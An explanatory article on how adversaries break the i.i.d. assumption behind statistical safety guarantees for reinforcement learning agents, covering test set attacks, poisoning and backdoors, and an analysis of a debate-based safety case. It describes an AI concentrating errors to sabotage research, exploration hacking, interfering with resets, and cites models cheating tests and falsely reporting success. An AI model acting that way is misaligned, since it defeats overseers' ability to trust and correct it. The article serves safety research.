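# How Adversaries Break the I.I.D. Assumption Behind Safety Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning Agents

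## What the i.i.d. assumption is and how attackers break it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and then faces a new situation that depends in part on what it did. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and many language models learn at least partly this way. Anyone relying on such an agent needs a reason to think it is safe. Engineers call the full argument for this a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting.

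The argument that a reinforcement learning agent is safe often rests on a statistical inference that because the agent behaved well in a large sample of cases, it will behave well in use. This inference assumes that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). An adversary who can choose the cases, repeat them or corrupt the record of them can break that assumption, and the sample then no longer supports the conclusion.

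### The agent and its task

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a version with a set of states, a set of actions and a probability distribution over starting states. A transition law gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a corresponding rule governs rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. One complete run of the task is an episode, or trajectory, and a policy's value is the average total reward it earns per episode.

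For a robot that fetches goods in a warehouse, the state is its position, its load and the positions of nearby people, an action is a motor command, and an episode is one delivery. For a safety argument, the reward matters less than whether the robot hits anyone during an episode. The error rate, written ε, is the probability that it does in an episode drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution must be stated because it depends on the starting states, the transition law and the robot's policy, and changing any of them produces a different distribution and usually a different ε.

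### Independent, and identically distributed

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the usual definition of the i.i.d. assumption, which is that all training and test examples are independent of each other and come from the same data-generating distribution. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

Independence means that one case carries no information about another once the distribution is known. A pollster who wants a thousand opinions might randomly pick a thousand residents of a city, or randomly pick 250 households of four and question everyone in them. Each person in the second poll may be as typical of the city as each person in the first. But people who live together tend to agree, so the second poll's answers contain less information than the first's.

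Identical distribution means that every case comes from the same source with the same probabilities. Suppose a commuter times the drive to work on twenty randomly chosen days in July and uses the average to plan for January. Even if the July timings are independent, they are a poor guide to driving in snow, and timing another two hundred July days would not help.

### How the assumption enters a guarantee

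The workhorse of statistical guarantees is Hoeffding's inequality. In words: the average of many independent measurements, each confined to a fixed range, rarely lies far from the true mean, and the chance of a given gap shrinks exponentially as the measurements accumulate. Score each episode 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not, and let ε̂ be the failure rate in n test episodes. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

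ε ≤ ε̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Foster and Rakhlin state the inequality for measurements in any bounded range, and it reduces to this form when scores are 0 or 1. The confidence level, 1−δ, reflects the randomness of the test sample, while ε describes the agent's behavior. With δ = 0.05, a tester who repeated the whole testing procedure many times on fresh samples would get a false bound at most one time in twenty.

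Hoeffding's inequality covers every possible number of failures, and is therefore loose when there are none. For 3,000 episodes without a failure it gives a bound of about 2.2 percent. A direct calculation does much better. If the true failure rate is ε, one episode is clean with probability 1−ε, and n episodes are all clean with probability (1−ε)ⁿ. The largest ε that remains compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

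(1−ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1−ε) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small ε, ln(1−ε) is close to −ε, so ε ≈ 3/n. Three thousand clean episodes give an upper bound on ε of about 0.1 percent. For other confidence levels 1−δ, the 3 becomes ln(1/δ), which is about 4.6 at 99 percent.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press article. They calculated that the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without failure to demonstrate, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This rate is 3/n, with each mile counted as one case. Strigini (2025) explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, that the RAND calculation assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes, which for a car includes the environment and the pattern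 of driving.

The derivation relies on independence when it multiplies probabilities, because the chance that all n episodes are clean equals (1−ε)ⁿ only if each episode is a fresh draw. If the 3,000 episodes were all replays of a single one, with the same starting state and random seed, the chance of a clean record would be 1−ε, and the 95 percent bound on ε would be 95 percent, which is useless. If they were a hundred near-copies of each of thirty warehouse layouts, they would provide little more evidence than thirty independent episodes, which give a bound of about 10 percent.

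The derivation uses the assumption of identical distribution twice, first to put the same ε in every factor and then to apply that ε to the next episode after testing. The first use can be relaxed somewhat. If the test episodes are independent but differ in difficulty, the chance of a clean record is at most what it would be if every episode had the average failure rate, so the 3/n bound still holds for that average. But only the assumption that tomorrow's deliveries come from the same distribution as the test episodes connects that average to tomorrow's failure rate.

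The developer must also choose the policy before the test. A developer who tries many policies on the same episodes and keeps one with a clean record has partly selected for luck. The standard correction, which Foster and Rakhlin use throughout, is the union bound, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ) for N candidates. With a thousand candidate policies, 3,000 clean episodes support a bound of about 0.33 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

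The other repair is to hold back some data for testing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this to language models. Its method selects a candidate model using one part of the data and tests it on the rest, returning "No Solution Found" if the test cannot confirm the safety constraint with the required confidence. The method works without knowledge of the data distribution, but relying on its result in deployment still requires assuming that new cases come from that same distribution.

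### Why reinforcement learning strains the assumption unaided

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, whereas a photograph in an image-recognition test does not depend on how the program labelled the previous one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) observed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this dependence violates the usual i.i.d. assumption and leads to poor performance in theory and often in practice. Steps within an episode are dependent by design. For example, the warehouse robot's current position largely determines where it will be a second later.

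Learning adds a further difficulty, because changing the policy also changes the data it learns from. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, who trained a neural network to play seven video games from the screen image, give a simple example in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). If the best move is currently to go left, most of the training data will come from the left-hand side of the screen, and when the best move switches to the right, the data will too. This feedback can trap the network in a poor solution or make its training diverge. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network can also forget how to play an earlier level once it reaches a different one.

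Mnih and colleagues used experience replay to break up the correlation between successive samples. They stored the agent's most recent million frames and trained on small batches drawn at random, which also averaged the data over many past versions of the policy. This makes the training data look closer to i.i.d., but the data are still not a sample of what the finished agent will encounter.

Guarantees for reinforcement learning therefore apply the assumption to something other than individual steps. One approach freezes the policy, resets the environment after each run and counts each whole episode as one case. The 3/n calculation then applies unchanged, however strongly the steps within an episode depend on each other. The other approach, which suits an agent that keeps learning, assumes that the transition law stays the same from episode to episode even though the policy changes.

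In the learning case there is no single ε to bound, so theorists usually bound regret, the agent's total shortfall in reward against a stated comparison. If f(π) is the value of policy π, π* the best policy and πₜ the policy in episode t, the regret after T episodes is the sum over t of f(π*) − f(πₜ). For example, if the best policy has a value of 0.9 and the agent's policies in three episodes have values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.85, the regret is 0.65. When regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. In the setting that Foster and Rakhlin analyse, all T episodes take place in the same unknown MDP, which corresponds to the "identically distributed" part of i.i.d.

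Online learning, a neighbouring field, drops the i.i.d. assumption and lets the data be arbitrary, even hostile. Foster and Rakhlin explain that nothing meaningful can be said about the learner's total loss on an arbitrary sequence, so online learning compares it with the loss of the best fixed predictor in some class. The difference is called regret. A bound on regret is a limited safety guarantee, because a learner with low regret can still have many accidents if the best predictor in the class would have had them too.

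### From accident to attack

These are all ordinary breaks that come from how the task works, and they aren't directed at the agent's weak points. A new floor surface in the warehouse changes the transition law and may well raise the accident rate, but nobody chose the floor because this robot slips on it. An attacker searches for the cases in which the agent fails, so a failure rate of one in a million doesn't protect the agent if the attacker can find that one case.

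Goodfellow argued in 2018 that "Security Requires Moving Beyond I.I.D." Until about 2013, in his account, machine learning struggled even with i.i.d. data, and few researchers cared about inputs that cause mistakes because mistakes were common. Once programs matched people on several benchmarks, researchers became interested in the mistakes that remained. Attackers can violate the assumption that inputs are identically distributed by using unusual ones, such as a doctored stop sign. They can violate independence with a "test set attack", in which they find one input that causes a mistake and send it every time.

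An input is adversarial because of how it was chosen, and the attacker need not alter it. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision program labelled it only "material". He counts the unaltered photograph as an adversarial example because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the program.

The order of moves also matters. Goodfellow argues that the defender usually wins if the attacker goes first, because the defender can train on the attacks. If the defender goes first, the attacker can adapt, choosing each move based on what the agent or the defence has done so far, and Goodfellow regards this as the main reason the problem remains unsolved. A safety test followed by deployment puts the defender first almost by definition. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, concludes that arguments from average behaviour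 give little assurance in a safety case if an attacker can force the system into rare but unsafe states.

### What the attacker touches

Researchers classify attacks on reinforcement learning in several ways. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, distinguishes environment poisoning, perturbed states, inserted actions and adversarial policies. Classifying attacks by what the attacker can change is more useful for judging a guarantee, because that determines which half of the assumption fails.

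Attacks on observations are among the most studied, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) models the attacker as a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), in the agent's input, without changing the environment. A strong attacker causes more safety violations while keeping the reward high, so an operator who watches only the reward doesn't notice. If ν stays fixed, the attacked episodes can still be independent, but they come from a different distribution than the tested ones, so the "identically distributed" part of the assumption fails. An attacker who revises ν after watching each episode also breaks independence. Unlike in image recognition, the damage can build up, because perturbations compound along a trajectory, as *Reward-Preserving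 Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. One misread shelf can send the robot down an aisle where it has rarely been, and its next decision is then worse.

An attacker may instead control an opponent, which requires no tampering. The opponent's behaviour is part of the transition law the agent faces, so a new opponent means a new MDP, and the games are no longer identically distributed. If the opponent learns from one game to the next, the games are also no longer independent. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which an adversarial policy, trained to beat a particular agent, easily defeated a well-trained opponent.

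The natural measure here is exploitability, which is how much worse an agent does against its worst-case opponent than optimal play would. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against opponents who choose at random. An optimal player does too, so no number of games against random opponents would reveal the difference between them. But an opponent who always plays paper beats the rock player every round. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, optimal play secures an average of 0 and always playing rock secures −1, so the rock player's exploitability is 1.

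Attacks on the environment change the transition law directly. The attacker may push a robot at each step with a force that depends on its state, or set a parameter such as friction once per episode. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that changing a few parameters per episode often gives the more plausible shifts. Altering the agent's action before it reaches the motors also changes the transition law, because the same choice now leads to different next states. All of these attacks break the "identical" part of the i.i.d. assumption. Episodes can still be independent if the attacker draws the friction afresh from one distribution each time, but not if the attacker chooses it based on earlier episodes.

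Poisoning is the corruption of training data, so it happens before there is a finished agent to test. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists targets considered in earlier work, including rewards, actions and transition dynamics. Altered training data no longer come from the distribution that the learning guarantee assumes. If the attacker chooses each alteration after seeing what the agent has learned so far, the data are not independent either. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports one result in which an adaptive attacker who altered rewards could induce a harmful policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states. However bad the training data, a clean test on held-out episodes would still give a valid bound for the distribution of those episodes. But it would miss a backdoor, which is planted behaviour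 that appears only with a trigger, if the trigger appears only in deployment.

An attacker can undermine the evidence for safety by corrupting a small part of the test data. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 percent will fail about 30 times in 3,030 episodes. If someone deletes those 30 records, 3,000 records with no failures remain, and the 3/n formula gives 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true rate. Both halves of the assumption fail because whether a record is kept depends on its outcome, and the remaining records no longer follow the distribution of episodes that the robot encounters.

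The agent itself may also choose where its errors fall. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI research assistant that makes mistakes in at most an ε fraction of cases. Their main worry is that it might place its harmful outputs where the human judges who supply its training signal cannot catch them. The tasks can still be i.i.d. and the figure for ε correct, but this behavior violates a further, often unstated assumption that errors occur without regard to the harm they do.

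An agent that behaves well in testing and badly in use needs some cue to tell the two apart. No reliable cue would exist if the cases in both had the same distribution, so the agent exploits a failure of the "identical" half of the assumption, perhaps a very small one. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error has the worst possible effect, rather than trying to predict where the errors will fall. They then require a setting in which an unacceptable outcome would take more bad actions than the error rate allows in a single run.

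## What an error-rate guarantee is worth when an attacker picks the errors

A bound of 0.1 percent on an agent's error rate does not specify which cases the agent gets wrong. This hardly matters when cases arrive by chance, but it matters a great deal when an attacker can search for one of those cases and send it repeatedly.

### Finding one mistake and repeating it

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked through the arithmetic of this test set attack on an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. Its error rate on ordinary pictures is r, the same quantity as ε. The classifier is fixed and deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same picture.

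The attacker begins by sending ordinary pictures, drawn independently. Each has probability r of causing a mistake, so the first mistake takes 1/r tries on average. From then on the attacker sends only that picture, and every answer is wrong. An attacker with m queries in all spends about 1/r of them searching and the remaining m − 1/r on certain errors. The error rate under attack is therefore

r̃ = (m − 1/r) / m = 1 − 1/(rm).

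Goodfellow's example uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 10,000 test images. A classifier with r = 0.02 makes its first mistake after about 50 tries and is then wrong on the other 9,950, for an error rate of 99.5 percent. (He gives 99.51 because he also counts the mistake that ends the search.) The classifier has not changed, and it is still right on 98 percent of ordinary photographs.

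For any r above zero, r̃ approaches 1 as m grows, so a low r doesn't protect a classifier indefinitely. With 10,000 queries, holding r̃ to 5 percent would require an r of roughly 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow doubts that this is attainable for many tasks, because some inputs are ambiguous and even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes. He thinks this unavoidable error rate is often well above 1 in 10,000.

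The formula understates the attacker's expected damage because it uses the average length of the search in place of its actual length, which varies a lot. The extra damage from short searches far outweighs the damage avoided in long ones. The exact average is 1 − (1 − (1−r)ᵐ)/(rm). The two results are close when the attacker's number of queries, m, is many times 1/r, but they differ noticeably when m is close to 1/r.

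| Ordinary error rate r | Average tries to the first mistake | Errors over 10,000 queries, by Goodfellow's formula | Errors over 10,000 queries, exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | below zero | 5% |

If r is 1 in 10,000, an attacker with 10,000 queries has a 63 percent chance of finding a mistake. To keep errors to an average of 5 percent of those queries, r must be about 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300,000 error-free episodes to demonstrate that rate. The warehouse robot had 3,000, so the attacker could still cause errors on 90 percent of queries.

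An attacker can exploit a reinforcement learning agent's failure by recreating the starting situation that led to it, such as a warehouse layout or an opponent's sequence of moves. If the agent and its surroundings are both deterministic, the failure repeats exactly. Otherwise, the agent fails from that start with some probability, perhaps a high one, and the attacker can keep trying.

The argument so far assumes that the attacker will accept any mistake. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer must search longer, which Goodfellow models roughly by dividing r by the number of categories. In the CIFAR-10 case, that means 500 tries instead of 50, which still produces 95 percent errors over 10,000 queries. A speech recogniser can output so many different sentences that blind search for a chosen one is nearly hopeless even without a defence. Safety arguments can seldom rely on this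 difficulty, because an attacker who wants to cause an accident usually doesn't care which one.

### When an attacker can probe freely

The search takes about 1/r tries, so the value of the guarantee depends heavily on how difficult or risky each try is. Goodfellow gives the example of a secure site where a guard photographs everyone at the gate and a program checks each face against a list of people with access. An intruder wears glasses with a specially patterned frame, hoping the program will mistake him for someone on the list. If he can test the glasses only at the gate, a low error rate is a real deterrent, because each failure may lead to his arrest and he will not get many tries.

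If the site uses commercial software, however, the intruder can buy a copy, search at home for glasses that fool it, and arrive only once he has them. He may not even need the same software, since inputs that fool one model often fool others. The error rate still has some value, because it is roughly the share of people who can get through with the right glasses, and a gang has to recruit one of them who also has the skills for the job.

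A detector of faked images has no such protection. Suppose it catches 99 percent of fakes. A propagandist can upload fakes from anonymous accounts at no risk, see which ones are flagged, and expect about one in a hundred to pass. Many different pictures would do the intended damage, so the propagandist can spread whichever one passes. Goodfellow adds that the detector's approval makes that picture more believable than it would be without a detector.

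An attacker with a copy of an agent and a simulator of its task can search privately for situations in which the agent fails. The search takes computing time but leaves no trace, so the agent already fails in the first episode of the attack that the operator sees.

### Why hardened models still repeat their mistakes

Most research on defences has addressed a different attack, in which the attacker takes an ordinary input and alters it slightly. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. A certified defence proves, for a given input, that no alteration below a stated size changes the model's answer. Researchers usually score both by drawing test inputs at random, rather than letting the attacker choose them, and then applying the worst permitted alteration to each. Goodfellow calls this measure "expectimax" because it averages over inputs and takes the maximum over alterations.

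A certificate covers one input and slightly altered versions of it. If the model classifies the input correctly, the certificate guarantees that it also classifies the altered versions correctly. If the model misclassifies the input, the certificate can guarantee only that the altered versions produce the same mistake, which helps an attacker who wants to repeat it. Adversarial training and certification both leave a fixed decision rule with some errors in it, and an attacker needs only one of them to succeed.

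Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that many published defences raise the error rate on unaltered inputs, so the defended model falls to a test set attack sooner than the undefended one. They also attacked the best defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time, which had withstood many attempts within the rules it was built for. Their attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and used no knowledge of the model. The median number of queries before the first error was six.

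### Randomising, abstaining and changing

Goodfellow concludes that randomising a classifier's answers, so that it doesn't always give the same answer to the same input, can reduce an attacker's success rate to 50 percent but no lower, unless r is zero. With randomised answers, each input x has its own error rate, rₓ. The attacker has to estimate rₓ for the inputs tried so far and decide when to stop looking for one with a higher rate. But if the model's most probable answer is wrong for even one input, the correct answer to that input has at most a 50 percent chance. An attacker who keeps using that input will therefore get errors at least half the time in the long run.

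For an agent that acts in the world, a failure can be intolerable even if it isn't the most likely outcome. Suppose a robot hits someone in one out of ten episodes that begin from a certain position. An attacker who can arrange that starting position every time will cause an accident once every ten episodes on average, even if the accident rate across all starting positions is low.

Abstention helps by lowering the error rate r, because a model that declines doubtful inputs will decline many that it would have got wrong. Unless it declines all of them, an attacker can still find an error by searching longer. However, theorists have proved stronger guarantees for abstaining learners in some settings.

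Goodfellow proposes that the model change while it is in use. In his deliberately simple demonstration, the classifier remembers every input it has received and abstains when one is repeated. The attacker can no longer exploit a known mistake, and new inputs produce mistakes only at the ordinary rate, so r̃ is at most r. No fixed model that makes errors can achieve this. If the classifier cannot abstain, it can answer repeated inputs at random, so an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer succeeds only at the rate of chance.

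Goodfellow does not offer this as a practical defence, and it has obvious weaknesses. Legitimate users also send duplicates, for example when two people ask a spam filter about the same email. An attacker can add a little noise to each copy, the defender can reject near-copies, and both sides can keep adapting. An attacker with a copy of the model can also find m different inputs in advance that the model gets wrong and send each one once, for an error rate of 100 percent. He hopes that a better version would change unpredictably, so that even complete knowledge of the model would quickly go out of date.

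He expects that a working defence will need several parts and will fail if any is missing. A model might abstain near the boundary between categories, where it cannot change its answers much without becoming inaccurate, and ask people for the correct labels when it detects suspicious activity. Limits on access would slow the attacker's search so that the model can change before the attacker finishes. Enforcing these limits matters a great deal, because with r = 0.1 percent and 100 queries per account, one account finds a mistake about 10 percent of the time, while fifty accounts working together find one more than 99 percent of the time.

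### Should developers simply lower the error rate?

Gilmer and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the test set attack. They argue that if an attacker can exploit any ordinary error, developers should reduce ordinary errors and assume that a defence which raises the error rate makes the system less secure. A classifier that errs over a larger volume of the inputs open to the attacker ought to be easier to attack.

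However, Gilmer and colleagues also found that on an artificial dataset with many dimensions, an attacker allowed small alterations could reliably find errors even when the ordinary error rate was below 10⁻⁸. Random sampling would need more than a hundred million tries on average to find one. The researchers saw this as a reason to reduce error, because on that dataset a model could become more robust only by making far fewer mistakes.

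Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, dissented in it. He argues that security depends much less on the volume of errors than on whether they are easy to find, shared between models and repeatable. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which adjusts every pixel in one step in the direction that most increases the model's error. The images it produces occupy zero volume among all possible images, yet an undefended model misclassifies nearly all of them. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. One hardened model in the paper loses enough ordinary accuracy that it is the better choice only if attackers are present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

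Much of the disagreement depends on how risky or expensive each attempt is for the attacker. If the attacker has to probe a live system at some risk, cutting the error rate tenfold makes the search ten times longer, and the advice of Gilmer and colleagues is sound. An attacker who can search offline just needs ten times as much computing, which may cost very little. When anyone can download an agent's weights, attackers can search offline from the day of its release.

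### A safety case that rests on an error rate

Unlike an image classifier, a sufficiently capable agent might choose where its mistakes fall, in which case no outside attacker would have to search for them. The debate safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a useful test because its argument depends on an explicit error rate and it treats this possibility as a serious concern.

The system in the sketch is a language model that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers train it through debate. Two copies of the model argue over whether an answer is right, a judge that imitates human judgement picks the winner, and reinforcement learning rewards the copies accordingly. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one copy breaks its conclusion into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. The training is meant to make honesty the winning strategy.

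After training, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, the agent works for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The harm in question is research sabotage, such as faked data or a false result that leads the company to trust an unsafe system. The argument has four main claims:

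1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better by switching to another policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting past ε, which is somewhat larger than ε′.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

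Buhl and colleagues acknowledge gaps in each claim. The equilibrium claim, for instance, fails if the model engages in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain successful strategies in training so that they are not reinforced. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out. If the first three claims do hold, they establish an error rate, and the fourth must show that an agent with that error rate is safe.

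Standard learning theory treats the ε failures as scattered at random according to the data distribution. When the alignment team at UK AISI introduced its research agenda in May 2025, it wrote that the worst case for safety is an advanced AI that "could strategically control the failures".

### Low stakes and the regret bound

In response, the sketch limits developers to using the system in low-stakes situations, a restriction taken from Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour over long periods matters, and those periods must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the system starts to misbehave, retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

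The formal version compares the actual system with one that acts as intended at every step. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as intended from then on. Start from the ideal history and replace the intended decisions with the actual ones, one at a time. The total shortfall is the sum of the losses from these replacements, and no single replacement costs more than some amount ρ. Christiano's goal is a total shortfall of at most O(ρk√T), where

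- ρ is the most that any single decision can cost,
- k is the latency, meaning how many decisions pass before the system has learned from a given one,
- T is the total number of decisions, and
- O(…) means "up to a constant factor".

The goal is meaningful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake. The shortfall per decision is then about ρk/√T, which approaches zero as T grows.

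Like other regret bounds in online learning, this one does not need the i.i.d. assumption, but it does need an assumption about the loss function. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, satisfies such a bound when the loss function is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no dips apart from the lowest one. But the loss of a neural network is not convex. Christiano acknowledges that the bound is unproved for neural networks and gives informal reasons to expect something like it.

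Christiano's calculation also supposes a perfect training objective. Debate supplies an imperfect one, and for that case Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

This version of the overall claim appears in a footnote as a suggestion, without a proof. The added term, ρε′T, is the total damage if a fraction ε′ of T decisions are wrong and each does the maximum damage ρ. It grows in proportion to T because retraining cannot remove these errors. Retraining pulls the system back towards the equilibrium of the debate game, and ε′ is the error rate at that equilibrium, so a judge who is wrong about a certain kind of question will be wrong about it again after the next update.

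If ρ = 1, k = 1 and ε′ = 0.001, and we ignore the constant, the learning term ρk√T and the residual term ρε′T both equal 1,000 after a million decisions. After a hundred million, the learning term is 10,000 and the residual term is 100,000. After that, the average shortfall per decision stays near ρε′ however long the system runs. AISI therefore describes the result of online training as an average-case bound, under which individual errors can still occur.

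### A thousand errors in a hundred runs

Suppose the agent takes 1,000,000 actions in 100 runs of 10,000 each. Its error rate is ε = 0.001, so it takes 1,000 bad actions in all. Sabotage succeeds if 50 bad actions fall in the same run.

If the errors occur independently at random, each run contains about 10, give or take 3. The chance that any of the 100 runs reaches 50 is less than one in 10¹⁶, so the deployment is safe in practice.

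An adversary with the same 1,000 errors can put them all in one run, although sabotaging a run takes only 50. If it instead puts 50 in each of 20 runs, it sabotages a fifth of the company's research. In both cases the error rate over the deployment is exactly 0.1 percent, so the guarantee holds even though the sabotage succeeds.

In this example, Christiano's ρ must equal the whole harm of the disaster, because ρ limits the harm from a single decision given the current state of the world, and once a run contains 49 bad actions, the 50th causes all the harm. The residual term is then 1,000 times the whole harm, so the bound guarantees nothing. A deployment can therefore fail the low-stakes condition even if a disaster takes 50 bad actions, as long as the agent can reach 49.

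### Do the sketch's replies close the gap?

Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as severe as possible, but this doesn't settle how many errors can occur in one run. They propose calculating the expected number of bad actions from the error rate and the number of actions, then comparing it with Z, the number of bad actions that sabotage requires. In their example, the expected number is 10 per run and Z is 50, which looks like a comfortable margin.

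However, an average of 10 is a weak constraint. Markov's inequality implies that a nonnegative quantity that averages 10 can reach 50 at most 20 percent of the time, and the economical adversary reaches exactly that limit. To lower the limit to one in a million, Z would have to be ten million, a thousand times the number of actions in a run.

The sketch also relies on isolating the runs, so that the agent cannot spread a plan across several of them. This stops errors from accumulating between runs, but the agent can still concentrate errors within a run by following a rule such as "sabotage questions about this topic". If one question in five is about that topic, the agent sabotages one run in five without any communication between runs. This can happen even if the runs are i.i.d., with questions drawn independently from the same distribution.

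Resets may not isolate the runs completely either. Buhl and colleagues note that the system might interfere with the reset, or that runs might coordinate without communicating, because the same system makes the decisions in each and can arrive at the same plan separately. Continued training also links the runs by design, because the updated weights are kept when the data centre is wiped. Buhl and colleagues add that the system may become more capable through this training and then need fewer bad actions.

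Retraining is the most substantial of the replies, since debate evaluates every action. If the judge recognises the bad actions, misbehaviour can last only until the next update. But with an update every 1,000 actions, a burst of 50 bad ones can be over before the first correction. An alarm that halts the run would be faster. If the judge does not recognise the bad actions, retraining has nothing to correct. Buhl and colleagues worry most about this case.

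As one more barrier, a checker model conducts a debate about the finished paper n times before anyone uses it, and the paper must pass every time. If a sabotaged paper has a 10 percent chance of passing one check, and the checks are independent, its chance of passing five is one in 100,000. But if it passes because of a blind spot that all five checks share, the chance remains 10 percent. The defence therefore relies on the i.i.d. assumption too, and an adversary would look for the shared blind spot.

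The replies therefore make sabotage harder but do not close the gap by themselves. Either of two guarantees would close it. The first would limit errors to 0.1 percent in every run, which allows at most 10 per run, wherever the agent places them. The second would keep the error rate so low that the whole deployment contains fewer than 50 errors. Here that means a rate below 1 in 20,000, and a longer deployment would need a still lower rate. The regret bound provides neither guarantee because it adds up losses over the entire deployment. AISI lists restricting what a system can do in the remaining ε cases as an open problem.

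### High stakes, and the Institute's later work

Buhl and colleagues concede that their argument works only in low-stakes settings. If a few errors can cause great harm, claim 4 fails by definition. Claim 3 also fails, because developers can't safely let the system err and then retrain it. Buhl and colleagues expect the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, and they don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques. They suggest it could be used sooner for early systems that do alignment research under careful restrictions.

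They have some hope that developers could extend it by applying the same checks to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, and by generating many candidates to reduce the risk further. They also find it plausible that human judges miss serious errors less often than trivial ones, which would make the remaining errors mostly harmless. That correlation is a conjecture, and an adversary would try to reverse it. UK AISI mentions averaging over many outputs, so that no single response takes effect alone, and says that online training is not a complete solution when the stakes are high.

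The Institute has also described a form of sabotage that even an error rate of zero would not rule out, if "error" means an incorrect answer. Many research and programming tasks have a large number of correct solutions. A misaligned system could always choose correct ones that also serve another purpose, such as code that works but leaves an opening for a later attack. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the exploitable search problem and propose training the system in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium leaves no such choices to exploit. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* still lists testing possible methods as open work.

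How seriously to take the worst case depends on whether real systems place their errors strategically. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* is based on an October 2025 talk by Geoffrey Irving, then the Institute's chief scientist and a co-author of the sketch. It describes two possibilities, and nobody yet knows which is true. Alignment may be a security problem, with an adversary to defeat, or it may be a search for training methods that lead to good behaviour.

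Direct tests have found little sign of the adversary so far. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, which is close to the threat in the sketch. They found no confirmed case. This is welcome evidence about average behaviour in the scenarios they tried, but a system that saved its errors for a few recognisable occasions could also have shown no confirmed sabotage in these tests.

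Errors can also concentrate where they do the most harm without anyone planning it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of the sketch's four authors, considers errors that arise without deliberate sabotage. It argues that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those they miss. Error rates also vary sharply with the task. The paper cites developers' figures for impossible programming tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

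Bowkis and colleagues apply the problem to the safety assessment itself. Suppose that ten studies each conclude that a new system is safe, and that each had a one-in-two chance of calling an unsafe system safe. All ten will be wrong about an unsafe system about once in a thousand times if their errors are independent, but they can all be wrong half the time if they rest on the same mistaken assumption. Such shared mistakes are more likely when the research is done by AIs that share weights and training data, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence.

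## Proofs that learning guarantees fail against an adversary

The test set attack works on a model that has stopped learning. An agent that keeps learning could in principle correct each mistake before an attacker repeats it, and learning theorists have worked out when this protects the agent. They found tasks that a learner masters quickly if cases are i.i.d. but may never master if an adversary chooses them. Each theorem holds only under certain conditions, so a safety argument can survive if the agent's situation doesn't meet them.

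### Learning a single number

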